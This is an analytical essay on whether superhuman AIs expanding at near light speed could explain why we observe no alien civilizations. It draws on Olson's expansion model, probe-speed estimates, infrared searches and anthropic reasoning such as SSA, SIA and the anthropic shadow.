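An AI that moved from each star to the next and stayed 40 years would spread at about a tenth of light speed, however fast its probes were. With hops of 3,300 light-years, it would make about 30 stops while crossing our galaxy, which would add 1,200 years to a warning that would otherwise last 100. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes instead go to nearly every star at once, and two or three generations of them fill the galaxy, but they would have to survive long trips through the dust. Two centuries of magnetic braking would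 also be significant compared with a 100-year warning. To cross our galaxy only a century behind its own light, an AI would therefore need few or short stops, durable probes and quick braking, as well as high speed.

### Would all expanders move at the same speed?

Olson gives a reason to expect one speed. The cost of a spacecraft rises from something affordable at 0.2 of light speed to infinity at light speed, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Every mature civilization would discover roughly the same practical limit, and those that wanted as much as possible would expand at close to it. (Olson took 0.2 to be practical because of plans that were current at the time, which looks optimistic beside Bailer-Jones's assessment.)

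This argument supports a common speed, and would work equally well if the limit were 0.6 of light speed. It also assumes that expanders find it worthwhile to approach the limit. They have good reason to go fast, since the universe's expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. If probes regain their full speed at regular stops, the volume they can ever reach is proportional to the cube of that speed. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 of light speed multiplies the volume by almost six, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds a third. But going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 3% and takes 3.5 times the energy per kilogram, so an AI without rivals might well stop at 0.99.

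Rivals would change that, because racing each other would push them all toward whatever speed limit dust and radiation impose. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sets out for a target 200 light-years away at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 0.55 of light speed, but if it first spends some years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can launch faster probes and arrive after 214 years.

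If speeds do vary, most of the expanders anyone can see are slow. Suppose nine in ten move at 0.99 of light speed and the tenth at 0.5. Averaging the visible shell's share, 1 − v³, over both groups gives 11%, nearly four times the figure for the fast ones alone. About three quarters of the expanders we should expect to see would be slow. The reply therefore holds only if nearly all expanders are fast, and a high average speed is not enough.

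### What could we see before launch?

The swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes only 31 years to build and hours to power the launch, and they doubt that we would notice a single enclosed star in a distant galaxy. An AI could also use a hundredth of the swarm, which would block only about 1% of the star's light and could power the fusion launch in 25 days.

Lasers might be easier to see, since a beam that pushes a probe toward our galaxy also points toward us. Any light that missed the sail would get here before the probe. But we would have to be looking when that light arrived, and coilguns would produce no such beam.

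The commenter who proposed that a civilization goes from detectable to superhuman AI in less than 200 years was extrapolating from humanity alone, which has not yet built superhuman AI. Armstrong and Sandberg support a narrower claim, that a civilization could finish the launches in as little as a few decades after acquiring the dangerous technologies. They allow a few millennia for humans to develop the AI and replicators first.

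An AI might also have reason to wait. Sandberg points out that a later, faster probe overtakes an earlier one if the delay is shorter than L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂), where L is the distance in light-years. Over a billion light-years, an AI could spend up to 9 million years improving its probes from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed, and the faster probes would still arrive first. Fear of competitors might make it launch at once, and it could also send slow probes first and fast ones later. But the figure of two centuries doesn't follow from the physics. This matters mainly for AIs close enough for us to see them preparing.

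### How fast is fast enough?

Speeds of 50% and 80% of light speed have the best support. Armstrong and Sandberg give masses, fuels and energy budgets for both, though they only sketch the launcher and the tiny engines. At 99%, there is enough energy and a slender probe could survive the gas in its path, but stopping requires either antimatter rockets or magnetic sails that nobody has shown to work at that speed. At 99.9%, shielding is more uncertain, and the front has to advance by sending probes directly over long distances. I know of no calculation that rules this speed out or makes it likely. Kipping's model takes speed as an input, with values of both 10% of light speed and nearly light speed, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

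The visible shell's share is 49% at 0.8 of light speed, 10% at about 0.965 and 1% at about 0.997. The fastest front with a worked-out fusion design travels at 0.8, so it would hide only about half of the expanders whose light has reached us. The reply works well only if fronts travel at 0.97 of light speed or more, which depends on solving the problems of braking and shielding.

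## How many expanding AIs could exist without our seeing one?

The near-light-speed reply works only if expanding AIs are rare enough that none has reached us. But if they are much rarer than that, we would see none however fast they expanded, so their speed wouldn't be the reason. The reply therefore matters only if expanding AIs appear at a rate somewhere in between, where we would probably notice slow expanders and miss fast ones. We can work out how wide that range of rates is using a model that Olson developed in several papers.

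### Olson's model

Olson took the mathematics from the physics of the early universe, where bubbles of a new phase of matter can appear at random points, grow and merge until they fill all of space. In the simplest version, expanders also appear at random and independently of one another. They all spread in every direction at the same speed v, and none stops unless it meets another. The mathematics is the same whatever their motives. Olson mostly has deliberate expansion in mind, but also mentions an accident with a self-improving AI that finds no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

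The *appearance rate* α is the number of expanders that arise per cubic giga-light-year (Gly³, a cube a billion light-years on each side) per billion years (Gyr), at the most favorable time in cosmic history. It is the product of two unknowns, α = γq, where γ is the rate at which human-stage civilizations arise and q is the share of them that lead to an expander. Volumes are measured at their present-day size, so the expansion of space doesn't change the count.

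Expanders can't have been equally likely at all times, since planets had to form and life had to evolve. A weight F(t), between 0 and 1, allows for this. In the simplified version that Olson uses for quick calculations, F is zero until the universe is 7 billion years old, climbs to 1 at 11 billion years and then slowly falls. At each past moment t, our past light cone takes in a sphere of space with volume V(t). Weighting that volume by F and adding it up over cosmic history gives

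s = ∫ F(t) V(t) dt ≈ 1,268 Gly³ · Gyr

This is the weighted volume of our past light cone. Multiplying it by α gives the average number of expanders that would have started close enough and early enough for their light to have reached us.

To find how much of the universe is still untouched, pick a place at random. It is untouched if no expander started in its past expansion cone. That cone always has v³ times the volume of the light cone, so the average number of expanders starting in it is αv³s. When events are random and independent and m of them happen on average, the chance that none happens is e^(−m). So

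untouched share = exp(−αv³s)

and the filled fraction h, the share that expanders have already taken, is 1 − exp(−αv³s).

There is one complication. No new expander can arise in space that another has already taken, so the starts aren't quite independent. Olson deals with this by counting such impossible expanders anyway. An imaginary expander that starts inside a real one's territory and moves at the same speed can never get ahead of it, so including it doesn't change which places have been reached. (This works only if all speeds are equal, because a fast imaginary expander could break out of a slow real one.)

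### The chance of seeing at least one

To get the average number of expanders visible from an untouched place, we subtract the past expansion cone, since a front from there would already have arrived:

α(s − v³s) = α(1 − v³)s

Knowing that this cone is empty tells us nothing about the rest of the light cone, because the starts are independent.

The average is slightly too high because it includes some imaginary expanders. The chance of seeing at least one doesn't have this problem, because whenever an imaginary expander would be visible, so is the real one around it. That chance is 1 − exp(−α(1 − v³)s). The formula for the filled fraction gives αs = −ln(1 − h)/v³, and substituting this leaves

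chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

α and s have dropped out, so we need to know only how fast expanders move and how much of the universe they have taken, not how common they are or when they began to appear.

Suppose expanding AIs have taken half of the universe. If they expand at half the speed of light, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99%. At 0.9 of light speed, the exponent falls from 7 to 0.37 and the chance falls to 23%. At 0.99, the exponent is 0.03 and the chance is 2%.

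| Share of the universe taken | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.99 | v = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 10% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 99% | 48% | 23% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 89% | 58% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 99% | 82% | 13% | 1.4% |

If AIs expand at 0.99 of light speed, they could have taken 99% of the universe, and someone in the remaining 1% would still have an 87% chance of seeing none of them. At 0.8 of light speed, the fastest speed for which Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a fusion design, that observer would almost certainly see at least one.

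These chances of seeing an expander assume that we can search the whole sky and would recognize an expander. Olson suggests multiplying s by the share of the sky we can search. A delay between the probes' arrival and the first visible changes lowers the chances further, sometimes by a lot. In one of Olson's scenarios, probes move at 94% of light speed and the changes become visible 800 million years after they arrive. Expanders have by now filled 98.8% of the universe, but an observer in the remaining 1.2% has only a 2.5% chance of seeing them. With the same fraction filled and no delay, the formula gives a 59% chance.

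### How rare is rare enough?

A natural dividing line is the rate at which a typical place would by now have had one arrival on average, or αv³s = 1. The untouched share is then e^(−1), or 37%, so there is still plenty of room for civilizations like ours. For speeds close to that of light,

α ≈ 1/1,268 ≈ 0.0008 per Gly³ per Gyr

To turn this into a number of galaxies, we need to know how many there are in a cubic giga-light-year. Hanson and colleagues use a figure of about 70 million per cubic gigaparsec, counting every galaxy with a mass of more than a million Suns. A gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years, so a cubic gigaparsec is 34.7 Gly³. The conversion is then:

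- 70 million ÷ 34.7 ≈ 2 million galaxies per Gly³
- one origin per 1,268 Gly³ per Gyr × 2 million galaxies per Gly³ ≈ one origin per 2.5 billion galaxies per Gyr

Most of those galaxies are much smaller than ours. Kipping uses a density that comes to about 290,000 galaxies per Gly³, which would make the threshold one origin per 370 million galaxies per Gyr. Counting stars instead avoids the question of what counts as a galaxy. Kipping estimates about a billion stars per cubic megaparsec, which gives a threshold of one origin per 4 × 10^19 stars per Gyr.

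The threshold also depends on when expanders could first appear. Kipping's model has the same structure as Olson's, but expanders appear at a constant rate from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the time life on Earth took to produce us. Spreading at close to light speed, they would have filled half the universe if only one galaxy in a billion had ever produced one. In Olson's terms, this raises s from 1,268 to more than 20,000 and makes the threshold about 17 times stricter, because early expanders have had longer to spread and started when galaxies were closer together. Kipping's more cautious starting date is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which adds Earth's 4.5 billion years to the age of the universe when the oldest known rocky planets formed. With that date, the figure becomes one galaxy in 240 million. So the 2.5 billion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, although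 the table of chances doesn't depend on it.

The threshold is sharp. If expanders were ten times as common, the untouched share of the universe would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If they were ten times rarer, it would be 90%. Whether we should be surprised to find ourselves in a very rare untouched place is a separate question, as is whether humanity's date of arrival limits α.

Faster expanders also have to be rarer if places like ours are to remain, although their fronts are harder to see. At half the speed of light, αv³s = 1 allows eight times as many expanders as at light speed, or one per 320 million galaxies per Gyr. At a tenth of light speed, it allows a thousand times as many.

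Since α = γq, the limit on how often human-stage civilizations can arise depends on the share of them that lead to an expander. If one in a hundred did, human-stage civilizations could arise as often as once per 25 million galaxies per Gyr. If nearly all did, human-stage civilizations would have to be as rare as expanders.

### A thousand expanders and an empty sky

The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, now has a radius of about 46 billion light-years and a volume of about 400,000 Gly³. At the threshold rate, more than a thousand expanders would have arisen in it by now. If their fronts moved at 0.99 of light speed, the expected number visible to us would be 0.03.

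Distance hides most of those thousand or more expanders. We see remote parts of the observable universe as they were long before anyone could have begun to expand, so on average only about one expander would have started early enough and close enough for light from its start to have reached a typical place. Its speed then determines whether people there could see it before it arrived.

Because of this, speed makes a difference only over a narrow range of rates:

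| Appearance rate α | Chance of seeing one at v = 0.5 | Chance of seeing one at v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.00008 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0.000008 | 0.9% | 0.03% |

In the top row, we would probably see no expanders only if they were fast. In the other two rows, we would probably see none at either speed. At ten times the top row's rate, we would almost certainly see slow expanders, while fast ones would have taken nearly everything. Olson reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Even if expanders travel at only half the speed of light or somewhat more, we are unlikely to see any unless α is within about a factor of ten of its largest plausible value, and our uncertainty about α covers many factors of ten.

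So the reply is correct that fast expanders could exist unseen, but for most values of α it isn't needed, because rarity alone would explain why we see none. Speed matters more if α is near the threshold. Someone needs the reply if they expect expanding AIs to be fairly common by cosmic standards, but not if they think such AIs arise once in a trillion galaxies.

### Our own galaxy

Within the Milky Way, near-light speed does not help explain why we haven't seen an expanding AI. A front moving at almost the speed of light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, and one at a tenth of light speed takes a million. If an expander arose here at a random time in the last 5 billion years, the chance that its front would still be crossing today is about 1 in 50,000 at the faster speed and 1 in 5,000 at the slower one. Otherwise, the front would have reached us long ago.

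*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) traces this reasoning to the astrophysicist Michael Hart. A spacefaring species would fill its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's lifetime, so most galaxies should be either full or without such species. Kipping's model includes a separate term for this. In the model, a galaxy stays unoccupied only if no front arrives from outside and it produces no expander itself. The chance that it produces none is e^(−λT), where λ is the rate at which expanders arise per galaxy and T is the time available. At a rate of one expander per galaxy per billion years, only 0.7% of galaxies would have produced none after 5 billion years.

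This limit is far weaker than one origin per 2.5 billion galaxies, but it needs fewer assumptions and holds even if nobody can travel between galaxies. If the Milky Way has produced many human-stage civilizations, something other than near-light speed must explain why none of them led to an AI that spread through it.

One objection is that colonization might leave gaps. Kipping cites models from the 1990s onward in which some settlements stop sending out new ones, leaving large regions empty. Some of the later models also account for some worlds being more hospitable than others, but Kipping answers that this matters less for machines, which don't need hospitable worlds. Even if such gaps exist, they do little to explain why we see no expanding AI. If we lived in one, the settled regions around us would be only thousands of light-years away, and an AI that had rebuilt them for its own use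 should be much easier to see than one in another galaxy.

### Civilizations that stop at the edge of their galaxy

The model assumes that no expander stops, and the reply depends heavily on this. Suppose some AIs fill their home galaxy and go no further, and that they arise at a peak rate β with the same timing as the expanders. The average number whose light has reached us is

βs

with no factor of 1 − v³. We don't subtract the past expansion cone, because an AI that stopped at the edge of its galaxy never reached us, however early it started. We could still see its galaxy today if it went on giving off waste heat. The speed at which it spread affects only how long the galaxy took to change, which is a moment on this scale.

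If AIs that stop expanding were as common as AIs that keep expanding, and fronts moved at 0.99 of light speed, our past light cone would contain 34 stopped AIs for every expander we could see. At the threshold rate, we would expect about one stopped AI and 0.03 visible expanders. The stopped AI would probably be billions of light-years away, where a single altered galaxy is much harder to find than a whole region of them.

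Searches so far have covered much nearer galaxies:

- Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, looked for galaxies hidden behind screens only slightly warmer than empty space and found none among millions.
- Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used infrared data on 19,617 galaxies. They conclude that at most about 1 in 6,200 could be turning a fifth or more of a Milky Way's starlight into waste heat at around room temperature.
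- *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies gives off artificial radio waves on the scale of a whole galaxy's power.

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) question the infrared limit because Huang and colleagues left out galaxies whose infrared colors suggest an active black hole or a burst of star formation. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms might look the same. Huang and colleagues report that their limit hardly changes when they put those galaxies back in. Curtis and colleagues use a more careful method that models each galaxy's stars, dust and black hole together, but they have applied it to only 129 galaxies. They found no swarms, which means fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms intercepting a quarter of their starlight.

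These results rule out AIs that commonly fill one galaxy and stop, but not ones as rare as the expanders in Olson's model. At the threshold rate, the chance that even one of the 19,617 galaxies contained such an AI would be less than 1 in 10,000. If we haven't seen any, it is because they are rare or we haven't looked far enough, and the near-light-speed reply doesn't strengthen either explanation.

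In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson argues that few civilizations that fill a galaxy would stop there. Such a civilization has already mastered interstellar travel, has no basic objection to expanding and wants resources far from home. Travel between galaxies differs mainly in taking longer. With self-copying probes, a mild preference for expansion in any one of the galaxy's 100 billion star systems would be enough to start it. Olson's estimates hold up if about one in ten such civilizations goes on to other galaxies, but would need revising if only one in a thousand did.

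This argument relies partly on there being 100 billion separate chances to launch, and that part is weaker for AI. A galaxy under many independent rulers would have trouble preventing every launch, but a single AI in control of the whole galaxy might not. It would still have the usual reason to want more resources, so stopping at the galaxy's edge would be an odd choice. But at 0.99 of light speed, only 3% of galaxy-filling AIs would have to stop there for the sky to contain as many stopped AIs as visible expanding ones.

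## Does the fact that we have not been displaced count as evidence?

If expanders arose at ten times the threshold rate, only about 1 place in 22,000 would still be untouched today. But if their fronts moved at 0.99 of light speed, roughly three in four observers in those rare places would see an empty sky, as we do. Some people think we can take it as given that we are in an untouched place, because nobody like us lives in the others. On this view, our being in one is not evidence of how common expanders are. Others answer that we would be unlikely to be here if expanders were so common, so our being here is evidence that they are rarer.

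### The 2012 exchange

Both views appeared in the 2012 LessWrong thread that contained the near-light-speed reply. One participant objected that if intelligent life were common and expanded so fast, very few civilizations would still be arising under an empty sky this late in the universe's history. By now, most places where they might have evolved would be occupied or within sight of another civilization's expansion. Nearly all the civilizations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier. The participant thought this was a problem whether we consider the number of observers who see what we see or their share of all observers, and concluded that near-light speed doesn't help resolve the Fermi paradox.

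A shorter version of the objection starts from the facts that we see no aliens and that our planet had not been colonized when we evolved. Colonization would have prevented our observations as surely as a visible wave would have.

A defender of the reply still didn't see the problem, took our place in cosmic history as given, and considered the paradox resolved. If life is common, and young civilizations quickly and reliably produce superhuman AI that spreads at the speed of light, a random young civilization would still expect an empty sky, apart from the small chance of living where a wave is visible but hasn't arrived. An empty sky is therefore only very weak evidence against common life, but seeing another isolated civilization would have come close to refuting the defender's assumptions.

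The defender asked what a civilization should expect to see if it already exists in untouched space, while the objector asked how many such civilizations there would be.

### How speed moves the evidence

Olson's formulas give an answer to each question. Let λ = αs, the average number of expanders whose light would have reached us by now. The threshold rate corresponds to a λ of about 1. A random place is untouched with probability exp(−λv³). If it is untouched, the chance that its inhabitants see no expanders is exp(−λ(1 − v³)). Olson gives these formulas separately, without stating their product in this form:

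exp(−λv³) × exp(−λ(1 − v³)) = exp(−λ)

The speed has dropped out. With λ = 5, the numbers are as follows:

| Speed v | Chance that a place is untouched | Chance of seeing nothing from there | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0068 | 0.0067 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.013 | 0.0067 |
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.0067 |
| 0.99 | 0.0078 | 0.86 | 0.0067 |

This happens because a place is untouched and has an empty sky only if no expander started anywhere in its past light cone. The expansion speed determines how many of the expanders in that cone would have arrived by now and how many would only be visible, but it doesn't change the size of the cone.

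If expanders spread at half the speed of light, about half of all places would still be untouched, but almost everyone in them would see an expander. At 0.99 of light speed, hardly any places would be untouched, but most people in them would see no expander. So the faster the expansion, the more the evidence against common expanders rests on our still being here rather than on our not seeing any.

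If only the empty sky counts as evidence, its strength depends heavily on how fast expanders travel. Compared with a universe that has no expanders, the empty sky makes λ = 5 about 80 times less likely if they travel at half the speed of light, but only 1.2 times less likely at 0.99 of it. If the fact that we have not been displaced also counts, λ = 5 becomes about 150 times less likely at either speed, so assuming that expanders travel at near light speed no longer weakens the evidence against it.

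Hiding would make fast-expanding AIs harder to see, but it wouldn't make them less likely to have displaced us. With λ = 5 and v = 0.99, the chance of being untouched is still 0.0078.

### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

Philosophers mostly use one of two rules for this kind of problem, and Olson has applied both to expanding civilizations.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), we should reason as if we were a random member of a chosen class of actual observers, the reference class. A hypothesis gains support if it makes our situation common within that class, regardless of the class's size.

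The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation who would exist if it were true. It doesn't require a reference class. Olson uses a closely related rule, full non-indexical conditioning, which instead uses the probability that an observer with exactly our memories and observations would exist at all.

Under SSA, the alternative to our being here is that we would have been some other member of the class, whereas under SIA it is that nobody with our observations would have existed.

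If we apply SSA to human-stage civilizations that exist now in untouched space, every member of the class is untouched under every hypothesis, so being untouched can't favor one hypothesis over another. Only the chance of seeing nothing, exp(−λ(1 − v³)), can distinguish them. The defender reasoned in essentially this way in 2012.

Under SIA, we need the number of civilizations in our situation. It is proportional to

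γ × exp(−λv³) × exp(−λ(1 − v³)) = γ exp(−λ)

where γ is the rate at which human-stage civilizations arise. Both chances now count, as the objector said. Olson's calculation leads to the same place by a longer route. After an SIA estimate and then a complete search of the sky that finds nothing, the speed of expansion no longer affects the estimate of α.

But SIA also gives more weight to a high γ, so it doesn't simply favor the rarest possible expanders. If a fixed share q of human-stage civilizations go on to expand, a universe with more expanders also had more civilizations like ours. The weight SIA gives to λ is then proportional to λ exp(−λ), which peaks at λ = 1.

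The objector's claim about shares is harder to assess because it depends on which civilizations we count. If expanders were common, civilizations that arise late and see nothing would be a small minority of all the human-stage civilizations that ever exist, and the argument would then depend on when we arose. But they could be a large majority of the human-stage civilizations that exist now in space that expanders have not reached.

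Both rules have problems. SSA gives different answers for different reference classes, and philosophers have no agreed way of choosing one. SIA leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, in which a philosopher is so sure that the universe contains many observers that they keep believing it despite mounting experimental evidence against it. Olson points out that SIA is less extreme when applied to expanders, since too many of them would leave no room for us. But it still turns almost complete ignorance about α into a fairly narrow estimate, and Olson considers the use of SIA the weakest part of that paper's argument.

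### The firing squad

People often support the defender's position with the more general principle that an observation is not evidence if we could not have observed anything else. An example made famous by the philosopher John Leslie shows that this principle is wrong.

Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Suppose that, before the shots, the prisoner thought there was 1 chance in 1,000 that the marksmen had orders to miss, and that if they were trying to hit, the chance that they would all miss was one in a million. After the shots, a deliberate miss is about 1,000 times as likely as an accidental one. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but that doesn't change the calculation or mean that survival needs no explanation.

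If we reason the same way, the fact that we are untouched favors hypotheses in which expanders are rare. But our case differs in that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas we would never have existed if an AI had taken our region.

To see why that might matter, suppose that a billion prisoners face firing squads and a journalist interviews one of the survivors. Even if every squad were trying to kill, about 1,000 prisoners would survive. The journalist learns nothing about the marksmen from the interviewee's survival, because the journalist set out to interview a survivor. The survivor does learn something about them, because the survivor could not count on being one of the 1,000.

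Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that if probes exploited every planet they reached, observers could only find themselves on planets that no probe had reached, just as water-based life can only find itself on planets with liquid water. Simpson concludes that we cannot infer anything about how common "invaded" planets are from observing one untouched planet.

That is correct if all we know is that an untouched planet with observers exists somewhere. In a large enough universe, such a planet would exist almost regardless of how often expanders appear. But we also know that this particular planet is untouched, and most planets would not be if expanders were common. The dispute is over whether we may use this more specific fact.

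### The anthropic shadow

Researchers have had much the same dispute about natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that Earth's history makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because we can't find traces of a recent disaster that would have prevented our existence, however common such disasters may be. The *anthropic shadow* is the paper's name for the possible histories that we could never observe.

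In their simplest model, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all histories have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption that humanity survives. An eruption therefore occurs in one in eleven (0.05/0.55) of the histories in which humanity survives. If people in those histories take that as the real risk, they will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

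The factor grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have wiped us out. Their main example is a change in the vacuum that destroys everything it reaches. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are unlikely to trigger one, because Earth and the Moon have survived more energetic collisions with cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this should not reassure us, since we could not have observed anything else.

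A bubble of decaying vacuum is very much like an AI expanding at exactly the speed of light. If our survival is no evidence about such bubbles, it is presumably no evidence about AI expanding at near light speed either.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to how we should estimate risks. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and whether we could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

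To see why the factor of 5.5 is wrong, suppose Earth has had 110 generations, ten of which followed an eruption, and each eruption had a 90% chance of ending all life. We want to estimate the chance of an eruption in each generation.

Among planets that survive, we would expect about ten eruptions if the chance were one in two. If it were one in eleven, we would expect only about one, since planets with more would usually be dead. So, given survival, a record of ten eruptions supports a chance of one in two.

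But survival is itself evidence. If the chance of a disaster in each generation were one in two, the probability of life lasting 110 generations would be about 3 in 10^29. If the chance were one in eleven, the probability would be about 1 in 12,000. Together, the two pieces of evidence favor one in eleven by a factor of more than 10^18, and that is also the frequency the survivors observed. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues correct for the missing disasters but ignore the evidence from survival.

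Thomas also compares two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. Jill faces no danger from eruptions, so she could have looked at Earth and found it dead, whereas Jack could not have. They know the same facts about Earth's history, and each knows the other exists. Jill should clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack's only additional relevant knowledge is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why this should make his estimate differ from Jill's.

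We can imagine a similar observer who has watched our region since before the Sun formed and whom no expanding AI could displace. If λ were 5 and fronts moved at 0.99 of light speed, the observer would put the probability that an AI had taken the region by now above 99%. Finding it untouched would be strong evidence for a lower λ. If Thomas is right about Jack and Jill, the same finding should be strong evidence for us too.

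The strength of the evidence, however, depends on how the observer came to be watching this region. Thomas illustrates this with ten people who have lived to 100 on a Mediterranean diet. Their ages are excellent evidence about the diet if a researcher picked them at random when they were young, but they reveal little if the researcher went looking for centenarians. Similarly, an observer who searched the universe for a surviving civilization would learn little from finding one.

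We know about Earth because we are from here, so it seems more reasonable to treat it as a particular place that might have been taken than as one someone picked from among the survivors. This makes the objector's side of the 2012 exchange stronger. Thomas's argument doesn't prove it, because some philosophers would reject the premise that we should apply known chances in the usual way even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. Thomas expects this premise to be controversial, but points out that without it we couldn't use a coin's known chance of landing heads until we had worked out how the toss might affect the number of people in the world.

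Anyone who accepts this argument has to apply it to everything we know about Earth. An observer who had watched our region from the start would also have seen a human-stage civilization arise here, and would take that as evidence that γ is high. Taking both facts into account gives γ exp(−λ), the same expression as SIA. Our survival is therefore good evidence against very common expanders, but it doesn't show that they are extremely rare.

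People who accept the anthropic shadow can still draw conclusions from when Earth formed. Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that if disasters often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth. They used Earth's late formation to calculate, with 95% confidence, that such disasters happen on average at most once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas shows that counting our survival directly as evidence, with the same model, raises that minimum average interval to 4.5 billion years.

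### Would an expanding AI leave us alone?

So far, we have assumed that civilizations like ours never arise in space that an AI has taken. An AI might instead preserve planets with life on them. It would give up very little energy by doing so, since Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI with even a slight interest in living things might leave a gap in its Dyson swarm.

However, a slight interest in *existing* life might not be enough to allow for us. Earth had only microbes for most of its history, and if fast expanders were common, one would probably have arrived long before Earth had anything like an observer. It would have had to leave a planet of microbes, or even a lifeless one, alone for hundreds of millions or billions of years. It would also have had to tolerate a new technological species that might become a rival.

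Even rare preservation would matter, because AIs would control so much of the universe. With λ = 5 and v = 0.99, less than 1% of places are untouched. If expanders spared just 1% of the planets that would otherwise have produced civilizations like ours, more than half of all such civilizations would live inside an AI's territory.

Those civilizations would probably not have an empty sky. The AI would have rebuilt the stars around them, and they would see the results in every direction. This weakens the near-light-speed reply even if we use SSA and count only civilizations that exist:

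| Share of such planets that expanders spare | Chance that a human-stage civilization sees nothing (λ = 5, v = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 100% | 0.7% |

In the last row, nobody is displaced, and the chance of an empty sky is exp(−λ) whatever the speed. The visibility objection then applies in full. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, notes that new civilizations could keep arising freely only if almost all expanders held back, which Hanson seriously doubts. But the reply fails well before displacement falls to zero, because it depends on expanders displacing nearly everyone they reach.

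Expanders that spared us could also hide from us, as in the 2012 thread's idea of an older power that already controls our region. Simpson points out that we would not notice a harmless probe in the solar system if it were less than a few kilometres across. But an AI that leaves billions of visible stars in their natural state is using little of the matter and energy it has reached, so it is hardly expansionary in the sense meant here.

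### Why are we not among the AI's own minds?

An AI might also displace observers like us and fill the space with observers of its own, such as copies of itself, artificial workers or simulated people. If expanding AIs are common, these observers should vastly outnumber people on untouched planets, which makes it odd that we live on one.

*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2003) raised this problem for large civilizations in general. In the infinite universe that the theory of cosmic inflation predicts, some civilizations have spread across their galaxies and contain huge numbers of individuals. Unless such civilizations are unreasonably rare, most observers belong to one, so we should expect to as well. We do not, and the paper concludes that there is an important flaw either in our picture of the universe and how civilizations develop, or in this way of reasoning from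 our own existence.

Barta uses this argument against Hanson and colleagues, who treat our early date as evidence for expanders. They argue that we are not among the many observers who might later have evolved around long-lived red dwarf stars because expanders will take those places first. Barta replies that anyone surprised that we don't live around a red dwarf should also be surprised that we don't live in an expanding civilization. Expanders would therefore explain one way in which we are unusual but leave us unusual in another.

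Human-stage observers would be rare even under modest assumptions. Suppose that one in 1,000 human-stage civilizations produces an expander, and that each expander contains a million times as many observers as a civilization like ours. Only about 0.1% of observers would then belong to human-stage civilizations. A million is a very low figure for an AI that can use a whole galaxy.

We could avoid this problem by leaving an AI's minds out of our reference class. The class could include only observers who live on the planet where they evolved, which seems to be the class Hanson and colleagues have in mind. Barta objects that nothing forces us to choose that class over others. If we include everyone who lives on a planet, we are unusual again. If we include only people who evolved around yellow stars like the Sun, we are trivially typical, but there is no longer a puzzle about red dwarfs for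 expanders to explain. And if we may leave out an AI's minds because we know we aren't among them, we may leave out observers around red dwarfs for the same reason.

Another suggestion is to include only observers we have observed. That makes us typical by definition, but it also stops us from drawing any conclusion about unseen observers.

Simpson doesn't consider the variety of reference classes a problem, as long as we don't choose them to get a particular result. We can rank ourselves by how far north we were born among Scots, Europeans or all humans, and use each ranking to estimate the size of that group. This works when we want to know how large a group is. It doesn't tell us which group to use when the answer depends on whether displaced places and artificial minds are part of the comparison:

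| Rule and reference class | Does being untouched count? | Does seeing nothing count? |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, observers with exactly our observations | No | No |
| SSA, human-stage civilizations in untouched space now | No | Yes |
| SSA, human-stage civilizations of all dates | Partly, through our date | Yes |
| SSA, all observers, including an AI's minds | Yes, if the AI has many minds | Yes |
| SIA | Yes | Yes |

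The first class is too narrow to use here. Everyone in it sees an empty sky, so an empty sky would not count as evidence even against slow expanders that would be visible from almost everywhere. The near-light-speed reply depends on the second class, which has to include people who see a wave coming but leave out both the minds behind the wave and people who lived at other times. That choice is possible, but it is hard to find a reason for it other than that it gives the desired answer.

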